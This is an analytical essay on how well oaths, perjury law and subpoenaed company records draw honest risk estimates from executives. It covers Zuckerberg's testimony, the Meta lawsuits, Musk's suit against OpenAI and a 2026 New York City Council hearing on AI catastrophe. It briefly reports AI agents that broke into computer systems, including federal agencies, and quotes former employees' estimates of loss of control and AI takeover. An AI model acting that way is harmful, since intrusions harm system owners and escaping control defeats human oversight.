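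The following month, prosecutors charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with one count each of lying to Congress about Hunter Biden's laptop (CBS News, *2 ex-FBI officials charged with lying to Congress about Hunter Biden laptop probe*). A magistrate judge dismissed the complaint on 2 November, though the government can still seek an indictment. According to the Associated Press' *Judge cites 'weaponization' in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents accused of lying* (2026), he found no sign of a motive to deceive and no direct evidence that the officials had deliberately lied. He also noted that the complaint described their testimony as sworn when neither had been under oath.

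A committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness, but cannot bring the case itself. In July 2026 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, referred the former special counsel Jack Smith for prosecution, according to ABC News (2026). Crowell's *The Risky Fifth* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says the referral relied on a single passage from an hours-long deposition.

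The risk of a referral may make witnesses say less rather than be more truthful. An honest executive who expects hostile members to search the transcript for mistakes has good reason to answer briefly or not at all. A week after the Smith referral, the former government scientist Anthony Fauci appeared before a Senate committee and invoked the Fifth Amendment more than 100 times. The committee still referred him for prosecution. Two days after his appearance, an appeals court confirmed that the Fifth Amendment applies in congressional investigations but held that a witness must appear in order to invoke it.

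These cases suggest that an executive who gives a slightly misleading answer about risk is unlikely to be convicted. They do not show how often witnesses lie. Prosecutions could be rare because most witnesses tell the truth, because witnesses mislead without telling a provable lie, or because the Justice Department has other priorities.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an executive owns $500 million of shares in a developer, and a candid answer about catastrophic risk would lower the share price by 2 per cent. A false answer would avoid that $10 million loss. These figures are made up to show how the incentives combine.

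| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Gain from lying | $10 million |
| Chance that a record contradicting the answer comes out | 10% |
| Chance of prosecution if it does | 5% |
| Chance of conviction if prosecuted | 50% |
| Cost of conviction to the executive, including prison | $20 million |

The chance of conviction is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 1 in 400. Multiplying that by $20 million gives an expected penalty of $50,000, far below the $10 million gain. Even if the executive would pay $1 billion to avoid a conviction, the expected penalty would be only $2.5 million.

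Public exposure could matter much more. If the executive would lose $30 million from being fired and disgraced if the record came out, a 10 per cent chance of exposure has an expected cost of $3 million, sixty times the expected criminal penalty. Raising that chance to 40 per cent would increase the expected cost to $12 million, more than the executive would gain by lying. On these numbers, an investigator who wants honest answers should care more about finding the records than about the length of the prison sentence.

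The calculation assumes the executive would lie whenever they expected to gain from it, and many people wouldn't. An engineer with few shares also has less to gain from a false answer, though they might lose their job for giving a true one. But the oath looks even weaker once we account for evasion, which the calculation leaves out. The executive could protect most of the $10 million with a vague or literally true but misleading answer, at almost no risk of prosecution.

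### Can a probability be a lie?

An executive who privately thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent but swears that it is 1 per cent could be committing perjury, because the statute covers statements that witnesses do not believe. *Bronston* might not help such a witness. The trial judge in that case had given the example of someone who entered a store 50 times but swore to five. Burger doubted that such an answer was even "technically true", because it understated a number in response to a direct question about it.

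It is hard to prove what figure a witness privately believes. An executive who wrote "10 per cent" in an email last year can say that new safety tests changed their mind. They can also say that the email was about any serious accident over twenty years, while the senator had asked about mass death over five. Many people have never settled on a number, and may honestly say 1 per cent one day and 5 per cent the next. A witness who says only that the risk is "low" is safer still, because no specific number contradicts the word.

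Later events would not show whether a witness had lied, either. A witness who believed the chance of catastrophe was 10 per cent but swore it was 1 per cent has lied even if no catastrophe occurs. If one does occur, a witness who sincerely believed the chance was 1 per cent may have been unlucky or foolish, but not dishonest.

Securities law deals with a similar problem when companies state opinions to investors. Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can be untrue in this sense if the speaker did not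 sincerely hold it, or if it contains a false factual claim.

The Court added that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits certain facts, because investors may reasonably assume that the company had some proper basis for its opinion. For example, a company could mislead them by saying it believed its conduct was lawful when it had not consulted a lawyer or knew that the government disagreed. But a company does not have to mention every doubt. The Court thought investors would not expect to hear about one junior lawyer's disagreement when more senior colleagues had approved the conduct.

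In a developer's share offering, the rule might cover a statement such as "we believe the risk of losing control of our models is very low". Investors could complain if the company had done no serious analysis, or if its own safety team had reached the opposite conclusion and the company left that out. One worried researcher would probably not be enough. The investors would also have to show that the omission mattered to the value of their shares.

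Perjury law has no such rule for omitted facts. In a footnote to *Bronston*, Burger explained that a misleading selection of true facts can be fraud because the speaker usually chooses what to present. At a hearing, the questioner largely controls what comes up. A developer may therefore have a stronger legal duty to explain the basis for its opinion when it sells shares than when its chief executive testifies to Congress.

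### Why a scoring rule doesn't solve the problem

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

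Take an engineer who believes that an accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year. If the engineer reports 10 per cent, the expected score is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

If the engineer reports 1 per cent instead, it is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.01)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0981

The false report raises the engineer's expected penalty by 0.0081 points, the square of the gap between the two probabilities. The expected penalty is lowest when the engineer honestly reports 10 per cent, but misreporting adds little to it when the event is rare. If a regulator charged $1 million per point, understating the risk would cost the engineer $8,100 on average.

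It also takes many forecasts for honesty to produce a better score. In nine years out of ten there is no accident, and the engineer who said 1 per cent scores better than one who said 10 per cent. Understating risk soon lowers the score of a weather forecaster who makes a prediction every day, but it probably won't lower the score of an executive who gives Congress a single estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

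A catastrophe creates a worse problem, because there may be nobody left to collect the payment. If the score counts only when the world survives, the formula loses its first term, and someone who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected score of (1 − p) × r². That score is lowest, and therefore best, when r is zero, whatever the person believes, so the same rule that rewards honest weather forecasts would reward this executive for reporting no danger at all.

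Some questions may never be resolved. If the senator asks whether AI will ever escape human control, a decade without it happening would not settle the question, because it could still happen later. People might also disagree about whether it had already happened. Without an agreed outcome, the witness's answer cannot be scored, so the rule gives the witness no reason to be honest.

### Do people lie less after swearing an oath?

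In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet, Stéphane Luchini and colleagues tested the effect of a promise that carried no threat of prison. They asked some participants to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth, then gave everyone chances to earn varying amounts of extra money by lying. One version used neutral instructions, and another reminded participants that saying something untrue would be a lie.

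The oath halved the number of lies in the version with the reminder but had a weaker effect in the version with neutral language. Participants under oath also took longer to decide whether to lie. The result suggests that an oath works best when people recognise that they are about to lie. A coached witness may see "I don't recall anyone putting it in those terms" as careful wording rather than a lie, especially after a lawyer has approved it.

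Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They asked 44 researchers to help propose and select honesty oaths, then tested 21 oaths against no oath. In the experiment, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could keep more money by underreporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one cut evasion by nearly half.

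The other 11 oaths had no clear effect, and neither experts nor the public correctly predicted which would work best. We therefore can't assume that the traditional congressional oath is an effective one.

Both experiments show that a promise alone can reduce lying, at least when the lie is easy to recognise and worth little. The players knew their true income, so they knew when they were misreporting it. An executive asked for the odds of a catastrophe may have no settled figure. They may also have spent years persuading investors, employees and themselves that the risk is manageable, and an oath can't correct an answer they sincerely believe for the wrong reasons.

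Executives at a hearing testify in public under their own names and could go to prison for a provable lie, which might make them more honest than an anonymous player in an online game. But they also have far more money at stake, colleagues to protect and lawyers who rehearse their answers with them. I expect an oath to improve honesty most when the question is a simple one about a past event and least when it asks for a probability, but no experiment seems to have tested that with real corporate witnesses.

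## What do subpoenaed documents show that oral testimony does not?

An oath probably does little to make a reluctant executive give an honest probability estimate, so investigators usually want the company's records as well. Employees wrote most of those records for colleagues, before they expected an inquiry. But whoever wrote a memo may still have to explain what it meant, and someone has to establish who read it.

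### How the two kinds of evidence differ

A memo shows what its author wrote on a particular date. Witnesses usually testify months or years later, when they have forgotten some things and know how events turned out. That knowledge can distort testimony about risk. In a 1975 study, psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher figures than they actually had for events they thought had happened. An engineer who testifies after an accident could therefore honestly overstate how likely it had seemed beforehand.

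Documents also come from people a committee would not think to call. A company usually sends someone senior to a voluntary hearing, while its files contain the views of junior researchers whose warnings may have gone no further than their manager. The files are a better guide to the range of opinion inside the company, but a single message is evidence of only one person's view.

Executives commonly prepare for a hearing with a lawyer, but few employees have a lawyer check what they write to colleagues. Internal documents are still not always candid. A researcher may choose an alarming headline to get a busy manager's attention, and a manager may write a reassuring note in case something goes wrong.

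Neither testimony nor documents give a complete record. A witness can limit their answers to what the questioner asks about. A document production can run to millions of pages and still omit the important file because someone chose a poor search term, claimed privilege or deleted a message. Some decisions are never written down, like the order that Toyota's managers passed on by word of mouth.

Testimony is often better than documents at establishing who knew something. Boeing's files contained the worrying simulator result, but the former chief project engineer's claim that he had not known about it emerged only in an interview.

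### What Zuckerberg told Congress about teenagers

On 25 March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg answered questions from two House subcommittees by video. He was chief executive of Facebook, which owned Instagram and renamed itself Meta later that year. The official transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2023), records no oath when the chair introduced the witnesses.

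Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, asked whether too much passive screen time harmed children's mental health. Zuckerberg said he didn't think the research was conclusive. He added that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental health benefits". He said passive use lacked those benefits but was not necessarily negative.

Rodgers then asked whether Facebook had done any internal research on how its products affected children's mental health. "I believe the answer is yes," Zuckerberg said. She put the same question to the heads of Twitter and Google, and her five minutes ran out before she had asked Zuckerberg what the research had found.

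Four Republican lawmakers asked the three companies for the studies the following week, NDTV reported. In August two senators wrote to Zuckerberg to request Facebook's research on young people. The company replied with a six-page letter that did not include the studies. It said it kept such research confidential to promote "frank and open dialogue" among its staff.

The findings came out in September because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied internal documents and leaked them to the Wall Street Journal. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A more careful version, in a presentation from March 2020, was that 32 per cent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

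Facebook replied that the newspaper had taken the slides out of context. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) argued for the company that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported a problem with body image, not all teenage girls. Of those girls, 22 per cent said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

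The company also published the slides with comments on nearly every page, but only after the newspaper warned that it was about to publish them, according to Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity*. Facebook pointed out in the comments that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries had answered the questions about body image and Instagram. It called the causal language in two of its researchers' headlines "myopic" because the survey had asked people only what they thought Instagram did to them.

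The objection is partly right. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points around one in three, and this sample was not random. Someone who saw only the 2019 headline would also misjudge how many girls it described. But the headline was Facebook's own, and Wells and colleagues mentioned that it summarised research on girls who had the problem. Even with the added context, more of these girls said Instagram made their body image worse than said it made it better, so the main finding still holds.

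Zuckerberg's answers in March were consistent with many of these results but incomplete, because he mentioned the benefits of social apps and left out body image. He may have believed what he said. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who thinks social media harms teenagers, told the Journal that Zuckerberg had said much the same in private, calling the research contradictory. It is also unclear whether Zuckerberg knew about the body image result. Wells and colleagues reported that a 2020 presentation to him cited the research, but that does not prove he took in the figure.

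Another exchange at the same hearing shows how a questioner might have found out. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, had read a newspaper report about an internal Facebook study of extremist groups in Germany. He asked Zuckerberg whether he had known about its finding that 64 per cent of members joined because of Facebook's recommendations. Zuckerberg replied, "Aware at what time?" Pallone kept asking, and Zuckerberg said, "I have seen the study." Rodgers could not have asked about the body image slides in the same way, because she didn't know they existed.

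### What the lawsuits added

School districts and state governments later sued Meta, which allowed their lawyers to demand files and question witnesses. The lawsuits revealed Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a court filing described by Carrier Management (2025). The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the result.

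A Meta spokesman said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reported. People who stop using Facebook know they have stopped, and may say they feel better because they expect to. That is a weakness in the study, but the filing also quotes staff who rejected the company's view that hostile news coverage had influenced the results. The documents revealed a disagreement that a single company witness might have left out.

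The same filing alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Project Mercury suggests that Meta could have given Congress a more informative answer. It does not prove Meta's statement false, because a study of people leaving Facebook for a week would not necessarily yield a figure for teenage girls on Instagram.

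In written testimony for a Senate hearing, Zuckerberg (2024) stated that existing research "has not shown a causal link" between social media and worse mental health in young people, citing a National Academies of Sciences review that drew on more than 300 studies. On 18 February 2026 he testified in Los Angeles, his first appearance before a jury on claims of such harm, according to Bansal (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that he still agreed with his 2024 statement.

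The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she had started using Instagram at 11. Her lawyers questioned Zuckerberg for much of a day and showed him internal records. Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg confronted with Meta files on teen use in social-media trial* that the lawyers believed these records undercut what he had told Congress.

One subpoenaed document was a 2016 email about increasing the time people spent on Meta's apps by 12 per cent over three years. Zuckerberg accepted that Meta had once had such goals but said "we changed that", according to Good Morning America (2026). The Daily Journal reported that another record contained an estimate that more than 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram, and that Zuckerberg acknowledged "a meaningful number" got in by lying about their age.

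| Subject | Zuckerberg's answer in March 2021 | Internal record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Social apps can have benefits; research on passive use is inconclusive | About a third of girls with body image problems said Instagram made them worse | Whether he knew this result, and whether Instagram caused the harm |
| Time spent | He did not give the Facebook feed or Instagram teams goals for increasing it | A 2016 email set such a goal | When the company dropped the goal |
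| Children under 13 | They "are not allowed on Instagram" | More than 4 million were using it | What he would have said if he had finished his answer |

None of the three records flatly contradicts him. His answer about time spent was in the present tense, so it could have been true if Meta had abandoned the goal by 2021. On underage children, he had begun to explain what the company did "when we find out that they are there" when Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, cut him off. He was evidently about to concede that some children broke the rule. The internal estimate showed the scale of the problem, which his testimony had not, and at the trial he had time to respond to the estimate.

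Documents left gaps that testimony could have filled. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about politicians' worries over young people's mental health. Fortune (2024) reported that the emails a senator's office later released include no reply from Zuckerberg. They don't show whether he ignored the message or answered it in person.

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable on 25 March 2026 and ordered them to pay $6 million in total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August, a judge added $567 million to that jury's $375 million, according to Ortutay and Yu's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to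 pay $567M* (2026). Meta has appealed against the Los Angeles verdict, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and promised to appeal in New Mexico. These verdicts on Meta's liability do not settle what Zuckerberg believed when Rodgers questioned him.

Settlements can end testimony early. A trial brought by several states opened in Oakland in August 2026, and jurors were due to hear from Zuckerberg. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay that sum to settle with 47 states just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying. Two months later, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026).

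### When "we have no number" is a good place to hide

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument about when a company's silence reveals that it is hiding unfavorable evidence. The argument applies to evidence that a company can withhold but cannot fake, such as a signed test report.

Suppose every firm has measured its product's risk on a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous), and all values are equally common. Everyone knows the firms have these measurements, and each firm wants to look as safe as possible. If they all stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so every firm with a risk below 0.5 would gain by publishing its figure. The remaining silent firms would average 0.75, so those below 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only the most dangerous firm has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call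 this process unravelling, and it lets outsiders learn every firm's risk without forcing any firm to disclose it.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if some firms may have no evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never made an estimate.

Let q be the probability that a firm has an estimate. Firms with an estimate below some threshold t disclose it, and those above t claim to have no number. Among silent firms, those without an estimate have an average risk of 1/2. Those hiding one have risks between t and 1, so their average is (1 + t)/2. The average risk of all silent firms is therefore:

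[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing t and being silent, so this average has to equal t. Simplifying gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is:

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

If three-quarters of firms have an estimate, q is 0.75 and t is 2/3. Those firms disclose any risk below 2/3 and conceal the rest. A third of them therefore hide their estimate, which is a quarter of all firms. Another quarter really have no estimate. Outsiders treat both groups as having a risk of 2/3, which is too high for the firms without an estimate, whose average risk is 1/2, and too low for the firms hiding one, whose average is 5/6.

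| Chance that a firm has an estimate (q) | Highest risk that firms disclose (t) | Share of firms with an estimate that hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.94 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | None |

A document search can raise q by identifying firms that have no estimate, which makes it harder for other firms to claim that they have none either. Suppose that investigators examine every firm and publicly clear four out of five of those without an estimate. The cleared firms make up 20 per cent of the total. Firms with an estimate make up 75 of the remaining 80 per cent, so q for this group rises from 0.75 to 75/80, or about 0.94. The threshold rises to 0.8, and the share of all firms that conceal an estimate falls from 25 to 15 per cent.

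Investigators can also raise q for one firm by proving that it made an estimate, even if they never see it. A list of withheld documents might include a memo titled "probability of loss of control", or a former employee might testify to having written one. The firm can then no longer claim to have no estimate, and outsiders have good reason to suspect that the estimate is bad.

If a search only uncovers hidden figures, and finds 80 per cent of them, just 7 per cent of firms keep an estimate secret. But a firm looks more innocent when such a search finds nothing, so fewer firms volunteer their figures in advance, and the threshold drops to about 0.56. A penalty for concealment would raise the threshold again.

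The model leaves out a lot, including that firms can word an estimate vaguely and that outsiders may not be suspicious enough of silence. It also treats q as fixed, although a company that expects a search can decide not to make an estimate, or not to keep it.

### How companies keep evidence out of their files

Tobacco companies involved lawyers in research so they could claim privilege over it. Two antitrust cases against Google show newer versions of this practice, as well as deleted messages.

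Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Google in 2020 over its app store. Google's staff used an internal chat service that deleted many messages after 24 hours unless someone switched the history on. A company has to preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit begins, but Google left each employee to decide which chats to save, and some employees reminded one another to keep the history off when discussing sensitive subjects. In March 2023 the judge, James Donato, found that Google had "intended to subvert the discovery process".

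Donato could not restore the lost chats, so at the trial that December he told jurors they could infer that the messages would have hurt Google's case. Outsiders in Grossman's model treat silence in roughly the same way. The jury sided with Epic, though nobody knows how much the instruction contributed.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google*, a separate case that the Justice Department had brought over Google's search engine. He described training that taught employees to avoid words that might look bad in an antitrust case and to add lawyers to sensitive emails. He wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no penalty for the deleted chats because a penalty would not have changed his decision on whether Google had broken the law, but he warned that the company might be less lucky next time.

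Google lost both cases, so the surviving evidence was enough. Investigators looking for an internal risk estimate might not have enough evidence. An antitrust case can rely on contracts, prices and market data, much of which other companies also hold. An engineer's guess at the odds of an accident might exist only in one chat message that is deleted after 24 hours.

### Do subpoenas discourage honest analysis?

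Facebook's letter to the senators raised an objection that many companies share. If employees expect outsiders to read what they write, they may stop writing frankly, and the company may stop studying its own dangers. That would leave the company less informed about those dangers without telling the public anything more.

Dye's model gives this worry some support. With q at 0.75, a firm that makes an estimate and can hide it expects outsiders to put its risk at 0.44 on average, because it publishes good results and buries bad ones. A firm without an estimate looks like a 0.67. Making the estimate is clearly worthwhile. If a perfect search exposed every result and every absence of one, both firms would expect to look like a 0.5. The estimate would no longer improve the firm's image, and the cost of the study or the fear of a lawsuit could be enough to stop it. (A firm might still want the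 estimate to make its product safer, which the model ignores.)

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality and had evidence of harm removed. They said controls tightened after Haugen's leak. Meta denied suppressing research. If the researchers' account is right, it is evidence that exposure can discourage honest analysis, although the exposure in this case came from a leak and not a subpoena.

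The best evidence on how people change what they say when their words will be made public may come from the US Federal Reserve. Its interest rate committee recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members thought the recordings were not kept. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 paper that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

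Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the same meetings in a 2018 paper. After the change, newer members, who had more to prove, brought more data and covered more topics, but they joined less freely in the debate over what to do. Hansen, McMahon and Prat conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. A central bank with published minutes is very different from an AI company, and the bank's committee members could not stop holding meetings. But the result suggests that exposure can make analysis more careful as well as less frank.

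The Supreme Court was sceptical of the objection in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). A professor who had been denied tenure alleged discrimination, and the university wanted to withhold the confidential reviews because it thought reviewers would be less honest if they feared disclosure. The Court rejected a special privilege and suggested that some reviewers might instead back up their opinions with specific examples. Facebook's researchers could also have been more specific. A headline stating that a third of the girls with body image problems blamed Instagram would have been just as useful to colleagues and harder to misread.

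Companies also keep writing things down because a large organisation can't easily run a test programme or hand work between teams by word of mouth. The tobacco companies kept damaging papers through decades of lawsuits, and Google's files still held enough evidence for it to lose two cases. Records of routine work, such as the regulator's crash forecast for the 737 MAX, seem the least likely to disappear. Companies could more easily stop recording frank guesses at the odds of a catastrophe, since they can train and sell a model without writing any down.

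## What have AI companies said about risk under oath?

Frontier developers can avoid writing down how likely they think a catastrophe is, but an investigator can still ask their staff. Senators, New York City councillors and lawyers in a lawsuit against OpenAI have all questioned people from these companies. The witnesses gave serious warnings and some useful facts about how the companies handle safety. But in October 2026, when the New York City Council asked four companies to quantify the risk, none gave a number.

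### Altman's worst fear

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

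Altman said he expected a significant effect on jobs but thought it was hard to predict. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic testifying beside him, told the subcommittee that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal let Altman answer again. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

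Altman's testimony was consistent with the blog post but much vaguer, and he was more explicit about extinction when he wasn't under oath. In 2015 he had compared AI with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

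Unlike the tobacco executives, who had denied a danger that their companies' private papers acknowledged, Altman had published his fear, and Blumenthal had the quotation in front of him. Blumenthal made it easier for Altman to avoid the subject by suggesting a milder interpretation, and the subcommittee might have moved on if Marcus had not intervened.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific when he testified to the same subcommittee that July. He warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He did not give a probability for this, but a few months later he told a podcast host that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be 10 to 25 per cent.

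By May 2025, senators were more interested in competition. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called its hearing "Winning the AI Race". Altman appeared with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Much of the discussion was about chips, energy and China. In 2023 Altman had proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, but at this hearing he said requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

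He had clearly changed his emphasis on regulation, but this doesn't show that he had become less worried about catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is large may also think licensing would make it worse, for example by helping a less careful competitor. The two hearings are also a poor measure of how his beliefs changed, because the senators asked about different things.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

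Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose in order to make money. His lawyers could demand files and depose witnesses, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for its independent directors before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He also said that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. Someone who read only the memo might have assumed that he had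 seen more of this himself.

In a deposition that jurors saw on video, Murati described one event that bore directly on safety. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, another senior executive, and his account did not match Altman's. She testified that Altman's statement had not been true.

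Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. She did not consider that model very dangerous, but she wanted the company to follow its procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she accepted that OpenAI probably handled safety better than Musk's AI company.

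An investigator could check much of this against release dates, the safety board's records and Kwon's recollection. But a missed review does not show how dangerous anyone thought the model was, because an executive might skip one out of recklessness or because he believed the model could do little harm.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the dangers of AI, but Musk still testified that AI could kill everyone. He had already publicly put the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 per cent while running a frontier developer himself, so the lawyers did not force this admission out of him. The claim also helped his case, because breaking a promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit sounds worse if humanity's survival is at stake.

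The files contained more about money than about risk. In a private journal from 2017, for instance, Brockman asked himself what would make him a billionaire. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's structure and promises, so his lawyers had good reason to look for such documents. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had been careless about safety.

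### How New York got the companies to testify

House Democrats wrote to AI companies in August 2026, but as the minority party they couldn't force the companies to reply. The New York City Council had the power to subpoena the companies. It acted after a string of incidents in which AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into computer systems. The targets included several federal agencies, according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

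Between 15 and 17 September the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, wrote to the heads of Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company formed by the merger of Musk's rocket and AI businesses. Stan reported at the time that only Meta had agreed to testify by the deadline of Friday 25 September. Google and Anthropic declined. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies, to be served from 9 a.m. on Monday. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify, and Anthropic followed late that night. SpaceXAI did not answer, so Menin subpoenaed it on Monday.

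Three of the world's largest AI companies agreed to attend within a weekend of being threatened with a subpoena, but they did not send their chief executives. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations; Meta sent Shane Cahill, its director of AI policy and legislation; and Google sent Alice Friend, who directs its policy on AI and emerging technology. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models.

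The Council also wanted to hear from former employees. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Both men had already criticised the industry in public, so the subpoenas do not necessarily mean that they were reluctant to testify.

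All 51 council members could take part in the hearing on 5 October, which also covered 10 bills. One would bar companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city without an outside evaluator's approval, and would require a switch that lets a human shut it down. The companies therefore had a direct interest in how dangerous their products sounded. Short speaking turns were also a problem, averaging 44 seconds in the BetaNYC transcript.

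### "I don't know"

Menin asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) gives the fullest account of Dwyer's reply. "I don't know," Dwyer said, adding that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control.

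Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage did not matter, and said that what mattered was OpenAI's commitment to safety. The three percentages were examples, so it would be wrong to report them as OpenAI's estimate.

Cahill said he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Menin replied that being unable to quantify such serious risks was "troubling at best".

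Graham and Friend did not give a number either. Elsewhere in the hearing, Graham acknowledged a danger without indicating its size, saying that AI was powerful enough for mistakes to have "real consequences" for individuals, institutions and public trust, and that companies had to "work relentlessly" on the science of reducing the risks.

The former employees were much more willing to judge the odds:

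| Witness | Position | Judgement of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dwyer | OpenAI policy | "I don't know"; even 1 per cent would be unacceptable |
| Cahill | Meta policy | Did not have the framework to hand |
| Graham | Anthropic testing | No number |
| Friend | Google policy | No number |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | Loss of control is "more likely than not" on the current path |
| Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | "Roughly one in three" for an AI takeover |
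| Kokotajlo | Formerly at OpenAI | Developers are poor at noticing the problem and getting worse |

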